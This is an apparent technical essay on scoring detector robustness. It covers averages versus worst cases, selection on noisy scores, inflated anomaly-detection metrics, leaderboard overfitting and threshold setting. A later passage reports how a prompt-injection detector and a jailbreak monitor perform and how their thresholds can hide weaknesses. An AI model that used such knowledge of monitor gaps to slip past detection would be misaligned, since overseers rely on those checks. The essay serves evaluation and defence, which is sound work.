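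Averaging over k conditions reduces noise and gives developers credit for improving any of the k. But they can still choose whichever is easiest to improve, and the score doesn't show performance on the others. The ranking can also change with k. Y beats X when k is 4 but loses when k is 3, so an evaluator who chooses k after seeing the results can choose the winner. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with another summary, based on three important tasks in each area that experts picked before seeing any results. On the three safety tasks they picked, the deficit was 6.1.

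An equal gain in detection raises the product of the rates more in a weak condition than in a strong one, but gains in strong conditions still count. One more percentage point raises Y's product by about 3% in the fourth condition and by 1% in any of the others. Trade-offs remain possible, since doubling one rate and halving another leaves the product unchanged. The product is also hard to interpret, because it equals the chance of catching every version of a target only if the misses are independent, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds conditions, even if the detector does well in all of them. Small errors in a weak condition's rate have a large effect. An error of 5 percentage points in Y's fourth condition changes the product by 14%.

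### How far an average can mislead

Results from image recognition show how far an average score can exceed the worst case. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten image classifiers from a public robustness leaderboard. These classifiers sort small photographs into ten categories. They are not detectors, but scoring them raises the same question of how to combine test conditions. The leaderboard tests them against one type of alteration, in which every pixel may change by a small amount. Talluri added types that instead limit the overall size of the change, so some pixels can change more.

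In Talluri's results, average accuracy across the types of alteration was 12.3 points lower than accuracy on the leaderboard's own type, and accuracy on the worst type was 23.5 points lower. The average therefore exceeded the worst case by 11.2 points, not the 23.5 points given in Talluri's abstract, which is the drop from the leaderboard figure. The work is a single-author preprint, and the gap depends on how large a change the evaluator allows for each type, with no common scale for comparing changes across types. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, an earlier test of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing even when average accuracy improved.

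Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compared five aggregation rules in a mathematical model, where they could calculate the worst case exactly. The model describes audits of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. Each audit receives three grades from 0 to 3, for the auditor's independence from the company, how little technology the auditor's AI shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence is to falsify. For each of the 64 combinations of grades, the model gives the probability that the audit will find and report each of four kinds of fault. The worst case is the lowest of these four probabilities.

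When everything is at grade 1, switching to a fully independent auditor adds 5.8 points to the mean detection rate, and switching to an auditor with unrelated technology adds 19.2 points. Neither upgrade raises the worst case above zero, because two of the four kinds of fault leave no usable trace in grade 1 evidence. Better evidence is the only single upgrade that raises the worst case, by 17.4 points. A company that wanted a higher mean could choose either auditor upgrade and remain just as exposed to someone who knew which faults the audit could not detect.

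Ghanem and Al-Bander then combined the three grades into one score and compared it with the worst case, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean overstated the worst case for 92.2% of the combinations and a weighted sum for 90.6%. The minimum did so for 26.6% and the product for 15.6%. A fifth rule, which gives a perfect audit the top score and every other audit zero, never overstated the worst case, so a rule needs to do more than rarely overstate to be useful. The product understated the worst case for 34.4% of the combinations, compared with 23.4% for the minimum.

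However, the mean ranked the audits almost as well. Its rank correlation with the worst case was 0.68, against 0.69 for the minimum and 0.71 for the product. The minimum also has a weakness, since it stays at 1 after any one of the three upgrades, including the useful one. All these figures follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and they do not show how real audits perform. When they gave some credit to companies that audit themselves, the mean ranked the audits better than the minimum did (0.68 against 0.58).

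### Combining unlike metrics

Some aggregate scores combine different metrics as well as different conditions. Talluri's software, for example, calculates a "Security Score" that gives 40% of the weight to accuracy on ordinary images, 40% to the average failure rate of attacks, and 20% to the share of inputs for which a proof rules out a successful attack. One more point of accuracy therefore offsets one more point of attack success. Talluri argues for worst-case reporting elsewhere in the preprint, but this score averages across attacks.

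AURORA, an open-source tool by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, is a more developed example. It attacks classifiers that work on tables of data and produces a robustness score from 0 to 100. Silva and colleagues argue that existing tools generate attacks but leave users to choose and interpret the metrics, so a standard score would make evaluation easier. The formula is

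robustness = 100 − (A + M + L) / 3.

A is the percentage of attacks that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. M is the percentage of items whose classification changes. L is the accuracy lost, as a percentage of the original accuracy. AURORA reduces A and M when the altered items are unrealistic, for example when one network flow appears to use several protocols at once. It then gives the score one of five labels, from "not robust" (0 to 20) to "very robust" (81 to 100).

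The standard version of the score averages the results of all the attack methods, and the worst-case version uses the most effective method for each type of attack. Silva and colleagues tried both on a classifier that sorts network flows into benign traffic and three kinds of attack. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered flows correctly. It scored 65 ("robust") on the standard version and 13 ("not robust") on the worst-case version.

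The standard score is so much higher than the worst-case score because it gives weak attack methods the same weight as strong ones. The strongest method cut accuracy to 11%, while another changed no classifications. Without that ineffective method, the results for the other three would give a standard score of about 54, and the label would drop to "moderately robust". The worst-case score would still be 13. Adding attacks that do not work can therefore raise the standard score.

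Giving A, M and L equal weight also counts nearly the same thing twice when a classifier is almost always right on unaltered items. Nearly every changed classification is then an error, so M and L are almost equal. Under the strongest attack they were 89.2% and 88.6%. Together they have two-thirds of the weight, although they also count cases where the classifier mistakes one kind of attack for another, which would still raise an alarm. A network operator probably cares most about attacks that pass as benign traffic, which is what A measures in this test, but A has only a third of the weight.

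Silva and colleagues also tested the same classifier with attack methods designed for images, which produced impossible network flows. The classifier scored 83 on the standard version and 73 on the worst-case version. For the latter, the adjustment for realism reduced A and M to less than 0.2% each, while L, which AURORA does not adjust, was 81%. A third of 81 is 27, and subtracting that from 100 gives 73. The classifier in effect got credit for resisting attacks that were little test of it. They included this run as a warning and advise users not to treat the score as an absolute measure of robustness.

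### MITRE's lowest-level rule

Security teams also score the rules they write to detect intrusions. Such a rule, called an analytic, raises an alert when certain events, called observables, appear in a computer's records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at the American non-profit MITRE, rates how hard each analytic is to evade. The current version of its method, *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), has five levels. Level 1 is for details that an attacker can change immediately, such as a file name, and level 5 is for events that are essential to the attack technique.

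Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives the rules for an analytic that uses two observables, A and B:

R(A and B) = min(R(A), R(B))

R(A or B) = max(R(A), R(B)).

If an analytic needs two observables before it raises an alert, an attacker has to avoid only one, so the easier one sets the level. If either observable is enough, the attacker has to avoid both, so the harder one sets the level. An analytic that requires both a known file name (level 1) and an essential event (level 5) is at level 1, because renaming the file is enough to escape it. The mean would put it at level 3, although neither obstacle is at that level. Averaging also treats the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, while the minimum and maximum need only the order of the levels.

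This justifies a minimum better than general caution does, because the rule follows from what the attacker has to do. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) reports that organisations use the method and that Sigma, a public collection of analytics, has a flag for the score.

However, an author can easily raise the score by making an analytic useless. Suppose the author adds "or any program starts" to a level 1 analytic. An attacker can hardly avoid starting a program, so the level would go up, but the analytic would also raise alerts constantly. An earlier version of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* places false alarms outside the project's scope, though it notes that "or" may lead to more of them.

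The centre has since moved towards separate measures. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a calculator that reports three things about a set of analytics: how hard they are to evade, how well they separate attacks from normal activity, and how many known ways of carrying out a technique they can detect. On the coloured charts that many security teams use, a technique may appear green whether a team detects two of eight known ways to carry it out or all eight.

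The same centre uses a weighted sum for a different purpose in *Measure Threat Informed Defense*, where it combines an organisation's scores in three areas of defence into an overall score. This score can help managers follow progress, but it would be a poor guide to how easily an attacker could get in.

### The case for one number

A single score helps anyone who has to put detectors in order, such as a university choosing one or an organisation publishing a ranking. If one detector is better in every condition, none of the rules above will rank it lower, so the choice of rule hardly matters. When each detector is better in some conditions, somebody has to decide how much each condition counts, and the buyer can usually judge this better than the benchmark's designers. For example, a university that expects half of its altered essays to come from the fourth condition can work out that Y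 will catch 67% of its altered essays and X 80%.

Benchmark designers can reply that their weights are at least open to inspection. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on images and written instructions, gives every type of disturbance the same weight for this reason. It presents the overall score as a summary of one specified mixture of tests and notes that a robot with frequent communication delays may need different priorities from one that works in poor light. This defence is sound if the separate results are also available, as they are here, because readers can then apply their own weights. But published weights also show developers which conditions raise the score with the least effort, so developers still have an incentive to neglect hard conditions.

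Development teams have another reason to want one number. A team that tries dozens of versions of a detector in a week doesn't have time to debate four separate results for each, but with an agreed score it can discard most versions quickly. Working at that speed, the team can start to favour versions that do well in easy conditions before anyone notices, and the best of dozens of noisy scores will tend to be too high. A single score is therefore more useful for narrowing down the candidates than for approving the final one, when the team has time to look at every condition and at how detection changes with severity.

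A team can also optimise one metric and set limits on the others. It might maximise the mean detection rate, but reject any detector that catches less than 60% in some condition or flags more than 1% of altered benign items. Y would be rejected because of its 35%. Evaluators already do something similar when they fix the false-positive rate and compare detection rates. Limits are easier to discuss than weights. An operator can probably say what detection rate would be unacceptable for paraphrased essays, but may have no idea how many points of paraphrase detection are worth one point on reformatted text.

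Floors limit the neglect of hard conditions but do not end it. With a floor of 60%, a detector that catches 99% in three conditions and 60% in the fourth passes. Its mean of 89% beats X's, although an adversary who can choose the condition would rather face it than X. Once detection in the fourth condition reaches 60%, the developer no longer gains more from improving it than from improving the others. A fixed floor can also reject the better option. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum grade of 2 on all three measures for high-risk AI systems. In their model, an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 fails this requirement but has a worst-case detection rate of 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for an audit that just meets it.

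Noise matters here too, because a detector has to pass every floor. Suppose its true detection rate is 65% in each of four conditions, the floor is 60%, and the evaluator tests 100 targets per condition. The detector has about a seven in eight chance of passing in one condition, but only about a 59% chance of passing in all four. With 1,000 targets per condition, it would pass all four more than 99% of the time.

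## What happens when detectors are selected by their robustness score

The highest robustness score is usually due to luck as well as quality, so the detector with that score tends to do worse in use than in the test, even if the test is fair and nobody has tried to game it.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose the true detection rates of the detectors on the market, for a fixed mixture of alterations, follow a bell curve with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.03. A test measures each rate with a random error that has mean zero and the same standard deviation, which is about what a sample of 230 altered targets gives. The measured score is M = G + ξ, where G is the true rate and ξ is the error.

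When G and ξ follow normal distributions, the expected value of G for a given M lies on a straight line through the mean, with slope Cov(G, M) / Var(M). The error is independent of the true rate, so Cov(G, M) equals Var(G), and Var(M) is the sum of the two variances. This gives

expected true value = mean + r(measured − mean), with r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

Here r = 0.0009 / 0.0018 = 0.5. A detector with a measured rate of 0.78 is 0.08 above the mean, but only half of that difference is likely to be real, so its expected true rate is 0.74. Detectors with a true rate near 0.74 are much more common than those near 0.78, and some of them score 0.04 too high by chance. A bigger test reduces this gap. With 2,300 targets, r rises to 0.91 and the expected true rate to 0.77.

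Luck also inflates the top score more when there are more candidates. If twenty detectors all have a true rate of 0.70 and each score has a standard error of 0.03, the highest measured score will average 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.756, because the largest of twenty standard normal variables averages 1.87. With five detectors the figure is 0.735, and with a hundred it is 0.775. A vendor can get the same effect by testing twenty near-identical versions of one detector on separate samples and reporting the best result.

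Selecting by score is still worthwhile. If the true rates of the twenty detectors have a standard deviation of 0.03, the top scorer will on average have a measured rate of about 0.78 and a true rate of about 0.74. The buyer gets a detector that is 4 points better than average, although its measured rate was 8 points above average. The best of the twenty would have a true rate of about 0.756, so the buyer loses less than 2 points to noise. Measuring the chosen detector again on new targets would give an unbiased figure, because the new errors did not affect the choice.

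### When stricter selection backfires

The score in this example becomes less informative near the top. Its correlation with the true rate is 0.71 over all detectors but only 0.35 among the top 5%, whose scores are close together. Even there, a higher score means a higher expected true rate.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the same model, M = G + ξ, to show that when stricter selection stops helping, and when it does harm, depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, the correlation among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

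For heavier-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang first consider true values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected true value rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off, after which stricter selection doesn't help but does no harm. If the errors follow a power law, which makes very large errors far more common than a bell curve does, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates. In that case, the score can be negatively correlated with the true value among the top candidates.

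The reason is a property of power laws. Suppose the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−β, with β above 3. Among errors larger than some value x, the average exceeds x by x/(β − 2), so the excess grows with x. A candidate with true value g needs an error of at least m − g to pass a high threshold m, and the candidates that pass have an average score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

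With β = 4 and m = 2, candidates that pass the threshold have an average score of 3 if their true value is 0 and 2.5 if it is 1. The worst candidates need the largest errors to pass, and they exceed the threshold by the most on average.

If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a very good candidate than from a large error. But when the errors follow a power law and the true values are bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value over all candidates. With ρ = 0.99, that limit is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

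These limits are too pessimistic for ordinary sampling error, which is close to normal when a test has hundreds of items. Robustness scores also lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot be arbitrarily large. But a flawed test can produce a few very large errors, as the one-sided test with invisible characters did in Shill and Nandi's experiment.

A few such errors can make the highest-scoring detectors worse, on average, than detectors chosen at random. In an invented market of 1,000 detectors, 980 are like the ones above, and 20 score 0.95 because of a flaw in the test, although their true rate is 0.50. The average true rate is 0.696 for all 1,000, 0.709 for the top half by score, and 0.691 for the top tenth. The top 2% are the 20 detectors with inflated scores, so their average is 0.50.

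Errors may also depend on the true values. For instance, the team with the best detector may be the one that tunes most closely to the benchmark, which makes its error larger too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such dependence. For normal distributions, r becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors and c is their covariance. With standard deviations of 0.03 for the true values and 0.02 for the errors, this factor is 0.69 when they are independent, 0.63 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.86 when it is −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the expected true value keeps rising with the score.

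They assume that the true values vary more than the errors. Without that assumption, c can be smaller than −a. The factor is then negative, and a higher score goes with a worse detector. This could happen with a score based on the drop in detection, which favours detectors that catch few targets to begin with.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value falls to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it falls only to the average. This is only one example, but among the flawed detectors in the invented market, the worst also have the largest errors.

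### How random scores matched real anomaly detectors

Some of the best-documented misleading scores come from time-series anomaly detection. These scores measure ordinary performance, not robustness to alterations, but choosing the best of several noisy results works the same way for both kinds of score.

A time-series detector scores every point in a series, and the target points form continuous stretches, such as the two hours during which a pump was failing. Researchers often summarise the flags with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R, another name for the detection rate:

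F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For years, most evaluations of time-series anomaly detectors applied a step called point adjustment before computing scores. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator counts every point in that stretch as flagged. The rationale is that a single alert is enough to make an operator look. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which adjustment raises a detector's recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

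Random flags benefit even more. Suppose 10% of the points in a series are anomalous, in stretches of 500, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. It will flag at least one point in any given stretch with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. Adjustment therefore raises its recall from 1% to about 99%, its precision from 10% to 92% and its F1 from 0.02 to 0.95.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021, revised 2022) confirmed in theory and in experiments that a random score could match the best published detectors under this procedure. High adjusted F1 scores were therefore little evidence that a detector worked, and a team that selected detectors by them might have done no better than choosing at random.

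Researchers proposed several replacements:

- **PA%K** counts a stretch as detected only if the detector flags at least K% of its points.
- **Range-based F1** gives credit for how much of each stretch the detector flags.
- **Affiliation F1** depends on how close in time the flags are to the nearest anomaly.
- **VUS** (volume under the surface) averages over all thresholds, as AUROC does, and also over a range of buffer lengths. A buffer is a margin around each anomaly in which a flag earns partial credit.

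VUS has two versions. VUS-ROC extends AUROC, and VUS-PR extends AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant of point adjustment, which counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags it within the first few time steps, and notes that random guessing is much less likely to score well on it.

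### An audit of the replacements

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that metrics differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from random guessing. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) asked how often random scores can match good detectors if someone makes N attempts and reports only the best.

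Lyu used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. In the median series, the anomaly lasts about 100 points and makes up 0.34% of the series. For each series, Lyu generated 41 attempts that contained no information about the anomaly: ten of pure noise, ten random walks, ten with a single spike, ten with regular spikes and one constant. Lyu also ran six real detectors and used their best result as the reference. The metric counts as inflated on a series if the best of N random attempts reaches at least 90% of that reference. The table gives the percentage of series on which the metric was inflated.

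| Metric | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Range-AUC-ROC (one buffer length) | 5% | 27% | 64% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUC-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With a single attempt, no replacement metric is inflated on more than 11% of series, but the metrics diverge sharply with several attempts. Affiliation F1 is inflated on more than 25% of series at N = 3 attempts, and the three metrics based on AUROC pass that level between N = 9 and N = 11. At N = 41, affiliation F1 is inflated on even more series than point-adjusted F1, which is inflated on about 76%. VUS-ROC is inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR is not, and the reverse never happens.

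AUROC is easy to inflate here because each series has only one short anomaly. Each value in a random walk is the previous one plus a random step, so the score changes little over 100 points and the whole anomaly ranks high or low together. As a rough model, suppose the walk's AUROC is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of ten random walks then exceeds 0.9 with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, close to the 60% that Lyu measured with ten random walks in the pool. Pure noise would hardly ever exceed 0.9, because with 100 independent anomalous points its AUROC would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 around 0.5.

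A random walk has low precision even when it gets a high AUROC by luck. If it ranks the anomaly above 90% of the normal points, its AUROC is 0.9. But a threshold low enough to catch the anomaly also flags the other 10% of normal points, so only about 3% of the flagged points are anomalous. In the median series, the best random attempt had an AUC-PR of 0.03, compared with 0.51 for the best real detector.

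Affiliation F1 has a different weakness. It gives a lot of credit for flags near an anomaly. A single random attempt typically scores 0.68. When Lyu shifted a perfect detection by four times the median anomaly length, so that it missed the anomaly completely, it still scored at least 98% of the reference in the median series.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and Lyu chose the six reference detectors. A weak reference would make the metrics look too easy to inflate. This does not explain the main result, because the real detectors scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the series where random attempts succeeded under affiliation F1 and the AUROC metrics, and better detectors could hardly have raised the reference. A weak reference does explain the high figure for range-AUC-PR (52% at N = 41), since the real detectors scored close to zero on the series where random attempts succeeded under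 that metric.

Lyu picked the best attempt separately for every series, which matters more. Having to use the same random seed for the whole benchmark makes the gain much smaller. In the rough model above, the average AUROC of random walks over 250 series has a standard deviation of 0.018, so the best of 41 such averages would be about 0.54. The high percentages are therefore relevant to results on single series, or to detectors tuned separately for each series, but they don't mean that a random detector could top a leaderboard based on averages.

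The results also vary between benchmarks. On two sets of spacecraft data, SMAP and MSL, the pattern was similar. On SMD, a set of server data on which the real detectors did well, affiliation F1 was inflated on only 7% of series and VUS-ROC on none, even at N = 41. On NAB, the share of inflated series reached 25% for VUS-PR and 35% for range-based F1. These four benchmarks have only 22 to 52 series each. Inflation was rare on all four with a single attempt, which supports Lyu's advice to report single runs or disclose N.

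Lyu also recommends metrics based on precision and recall, above all VUS-PR. But *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that VUS-PR results depend on the maximum buffer length the evaluator allows. On a benchmark of 870 series, a random score had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 without a buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. The ranking of the 32 real detectors also changed. MOMENT_FT came 13th with buffers of up to 2 points and first with buffers of up to 128. Anyone who can choose the maximum length after seeing the results therefore has another way to influence which detector ranks first.

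Sylligardos and colleagues include two of the people who developed VUS, and they propose a version that corrects for chance. It chooses a buffer for each anomaly, subtracts the score V₀ expected from random guessing with the same buffers, and rescales the result so that a perfect detector still gets 1:

(V − V₀) / (1 − V₀).

Random guessing should then score zero, but it scores 0.04 on average. The method chooses each buffer after the detector's scores are known, so some of the result is still due to chance.

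### Repeated use of one test set

So far, the candidate detectors have not depended on earlier scores. But developers usually test a detector, look at the score, change something and test again, which can produce much more overfitting than choosing from a fixed list.

In an extreme case, a leaderboard returns the accuracy of any submission on a hidden test set of 1,000 items, half of them targets. A participant with no detector submits 400 sets of random guesses. Each will be about 50% accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best of the 400 will be about 55% accurate. The participant can do better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 400 for each item. Each set now matches the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. It will be about 69% accurate on the test set and still 50% accurate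 on other items.

A team that keeps changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it does something similar, more slowly and often unintentionally. One team did this deliberately in a 2014 contest to identify Higgs boson events in particle-physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and came first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

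Kaggle, which hosted the contest, divides its test sets into a public part, which it uses for live scores, and a private part, whose results it reveals only at the end. A private set can still leak if organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

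*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that gives less feedback. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 3 points, the 400 random submissions would probably change the displayed score only once or twice after the first. The participant would learn almost nothing about the other submissions and could not combine them.

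With the Ladder, developers cannot see small but real improvements. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. Participants can also open several accounts to get more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

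In practice, overfitting from ordinary reuse often seems to be small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) summarises evidence that when researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks, accuracy changed but the models' relative progress was largely the same. It also cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

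The ranking of the top systems is less certain. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the best system on 5,793 public queries came third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the metric. Noise could account for much of that drop, because there were so few private queries. There is also less evidence about deliberate tuning. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on test data as common practice, and notes that earlier studies had not isolated its effect on a widely used benchmark.

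The overfitting may be mild because developers choose among fewer possibilities than it appears. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a proposal by Arora and Zhang to estimate overfitting from how much information it takes to describe a model to someone who knows the field but has not seen any test results. Twenty yes-or-no choices can specify one of about a million detectors. If all million had a true detection rate of 0.70, the highest measured rate would be about 0.715 on a test with 23,000 targets and about 0.85 on a test with 230.

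### Does this apply to robustness tests?

Detectors have less protection than many other systems against overfitting to a reused test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also cites evidence that reuse does less damage when a model has to choose among many classes. Detectors usually choose between only two, and many robustness test sets are small.

Robustness tests also return several results at once, which gives developers more feedback and more ways to claim first place. If twenty equally good detectors have a true rate of 0.70 in each of ten conditions, and each measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the 200 measured rates will average about 0.78. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* studies the related problem of benchmarks whose users weight several criteria differently and so disagree about which model is best.

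The reassuring evidence has a more basic limit, because it mostly concerns new items of the same kind as the old ones. Someone buying a robust detector also wants to know how well it will work under alterations that nobody has tested, and testing more items under the same conditions cannot show this.

Suppose the general level of robustness varies between detectors with a standard deviation of 0.03, and a detector's detection rate in any one condition differs from its general level with a standard deviation of 0.06. The mean of four conditions then has an error of 0.06/√4 = 0.03, even if each condition has unlimited test items. The shrinkage factor is again 0.5. A detector that averages 0.78 on the four conditions will average 0.78 on new items from them, but is expected to average only 0.74 on new conditions. Raising the factor to 0.9 would take 36 conditions.

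Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that new conditions are random draws from the same pool as the old ones. Zaro's network detectors scored far more than 4 points lower on unseen attack families than on modified attacks, and a private leaderboard of modified attacks would not have revealed the gap.

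## Why robustness tests are kept out of threshold setting

An operator can raise a detector's robustness score by moving its threshold, without improving the detector. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of unaltered targets and an average of 23% of altered ones across the mild and severe conditions, so the ratio of altered to unaltered detection is 0.31. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector catches 98% of unaltered targets, 84% of mildly altered ones and 50% of severely altered ones. The average rises to 67% and the ratio to 0.69.

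By either measure, robustness has more than doubled, but the false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 16%. Among 900 human essays, the detector now wrongly flags 143 instead of 9. If another 100 essays are machine-written, half of them mildly altered and half severely, the share of flags that are correct falls from 72% to 32%. The detector still ranks every item as before, so its AUROC in each condition is unchanged.

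| Threshold | False positives | Unaltered targets caught | Altered targets caught (mean) | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 1.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% | 9 points | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 98% | 67% | 31 points | 0.69 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 23% | 52 points | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% | 1% | 15 points | 0.08 |

The mean and the ratio keep rising as the threshold falls, and both reach 1 when the detector flags everything. The drop is zero at both extremes, because a detector that flags everything keeps its full detection rate and one that flags nothing has no detection rate to lose. The drop is near its maximum at a threshold of 2.33, so moving the threshold a long way in either direction would shrink it. None of the three scores includes the false-positive rate, so none penalises these useless settings.

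A limit on false positives removes the reason for using altered targets to choose the threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces the detection rate in any condition, so the lowest threshold that stays within the limit is best for both altered and unaltered targets. That threshold depends only on the benign items.

### Three separate mistakes

Some evaluators refit the threshold in every condition. The equal error rate, a common measure, requires this because it is the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed targets equals the share of flagged benign items. For the invented detector, that threshold is 1.5 for unaltered targets, with an equal error rate of 7%. It falls to 1.0 under mild alteration, with a rate of 16%, and to 0.5 under severe alteration, with a rate of 31%. At the threshold of 0.5, the detector catches 69% of severely altered targets but also flags 31% of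 benign items. An operator could not use a different threshold for each condition, because the operator would not know how severely an essay had been altered.

Refitting the threshold can also hide false positives. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI-v2, a prompt-injection detector, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts. The detector caught 35% of harmful instructions hidden in documents, but it also flagged 40% of harmless documents. When Biswas refitted the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless documents, it caught 2% of the attacks. It is a poor detector for documents at either threshold, but someone who saw only the refitted result would not learn that the installed version blocks 40% of harmless documents.

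Another mistake is to choose the threshold using the test items. Suppose an evaluator has 100 benign test items and reports the detection rate at the lowest threshold that flags only one of them. The stated false-positive rate is 1%, but the threshold lies just above the second-highest benign score. A new benign item has 2 chances in 101 of ranking among the top two, so the threshold will flag about 2% of new benign items on average. The reported detection rate is therefore too high for a 1% false-positive rate.

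The discrepancy grows when the stated rate is very low. Li and colleagues report detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a test set with about 100 human texts. With so few texts, the threshold has to be above every human text's score, and it would still flag about 1% of new human texts on average, ten times the stated rate. One text can also change the result completely. A detector called TOCSIN caught 79% of machine-written texts at 1% false positives and none at 0.1%, probably because a single human text scored higher than every machine-written one.

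More test data would fix that problem, but it would not help if someone chose the threshold to improve the robustness score. An operator who picks 1.0 because it gives a ratio of 0.69 will get a ratio of about 0.69 on new items too. The score is accurate, but it leaves out benign items, and the detector performs worse on those at the chosen threshold.

### Freezing the threshold

Evaluators can avoid all three mistakes by settling the threshold before any robustness test begins:

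1. Split the data into separate parts for building the detector, setting the threshold and testing. Keep related items, such as versions of one essay, in the same part.
2. Decide what false-positive rate the operator can accept, and write it down.
3. Score the benign items in the threshold-setting part, and choose the threshold that flags the agreed share of them.
4. Freeze the threshold, and check its false-positive rate on the unaltered benign test items.
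5. Run the robustness tests at this threshold, altering benign items as well as targets, and record the detection rate and false-positive rate in each condition.
6. Report the results without changing the threshold, even if they are bad.

The third step needs many benign items. When a threshold is meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points if the threshold is set with 400 benign items, and 0.2 points if it is set with 2,500. This step uses no targets, which is convenient because operators usually have far more benign items than confirmed targets.

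A development team can still use a bad robustness result to improve the detector. The improved detector gives different scores, so the team should set a new threshold by the same rule on benign items.

### How three evaluations set the threshold

Freezing the threshold prevents later adjustment, but its initial value also has to be sensible. Three recent evaluations set it by different rules. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests systems that search drone images for missing people. MGTEVAL, a platform by Li and colleagues, tests text detectors. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that watches a stream of jailbreak prompts and raises an alarm when no attack method it knows can explain them.

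| Evaluation | Data for the threshold | Rule | Where it stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisBench | Clear images | Highest F1 | Clear images and 27 altered conditions |
| MGTEVAL | Training or calibration texts | Set when the detector is trained or calibrated | Unaltered and attacked texts |
| Qian and colleagues | Streams from known attack methods | Lowest threshold within two alarm limits | Streams that switch to an unseen method |

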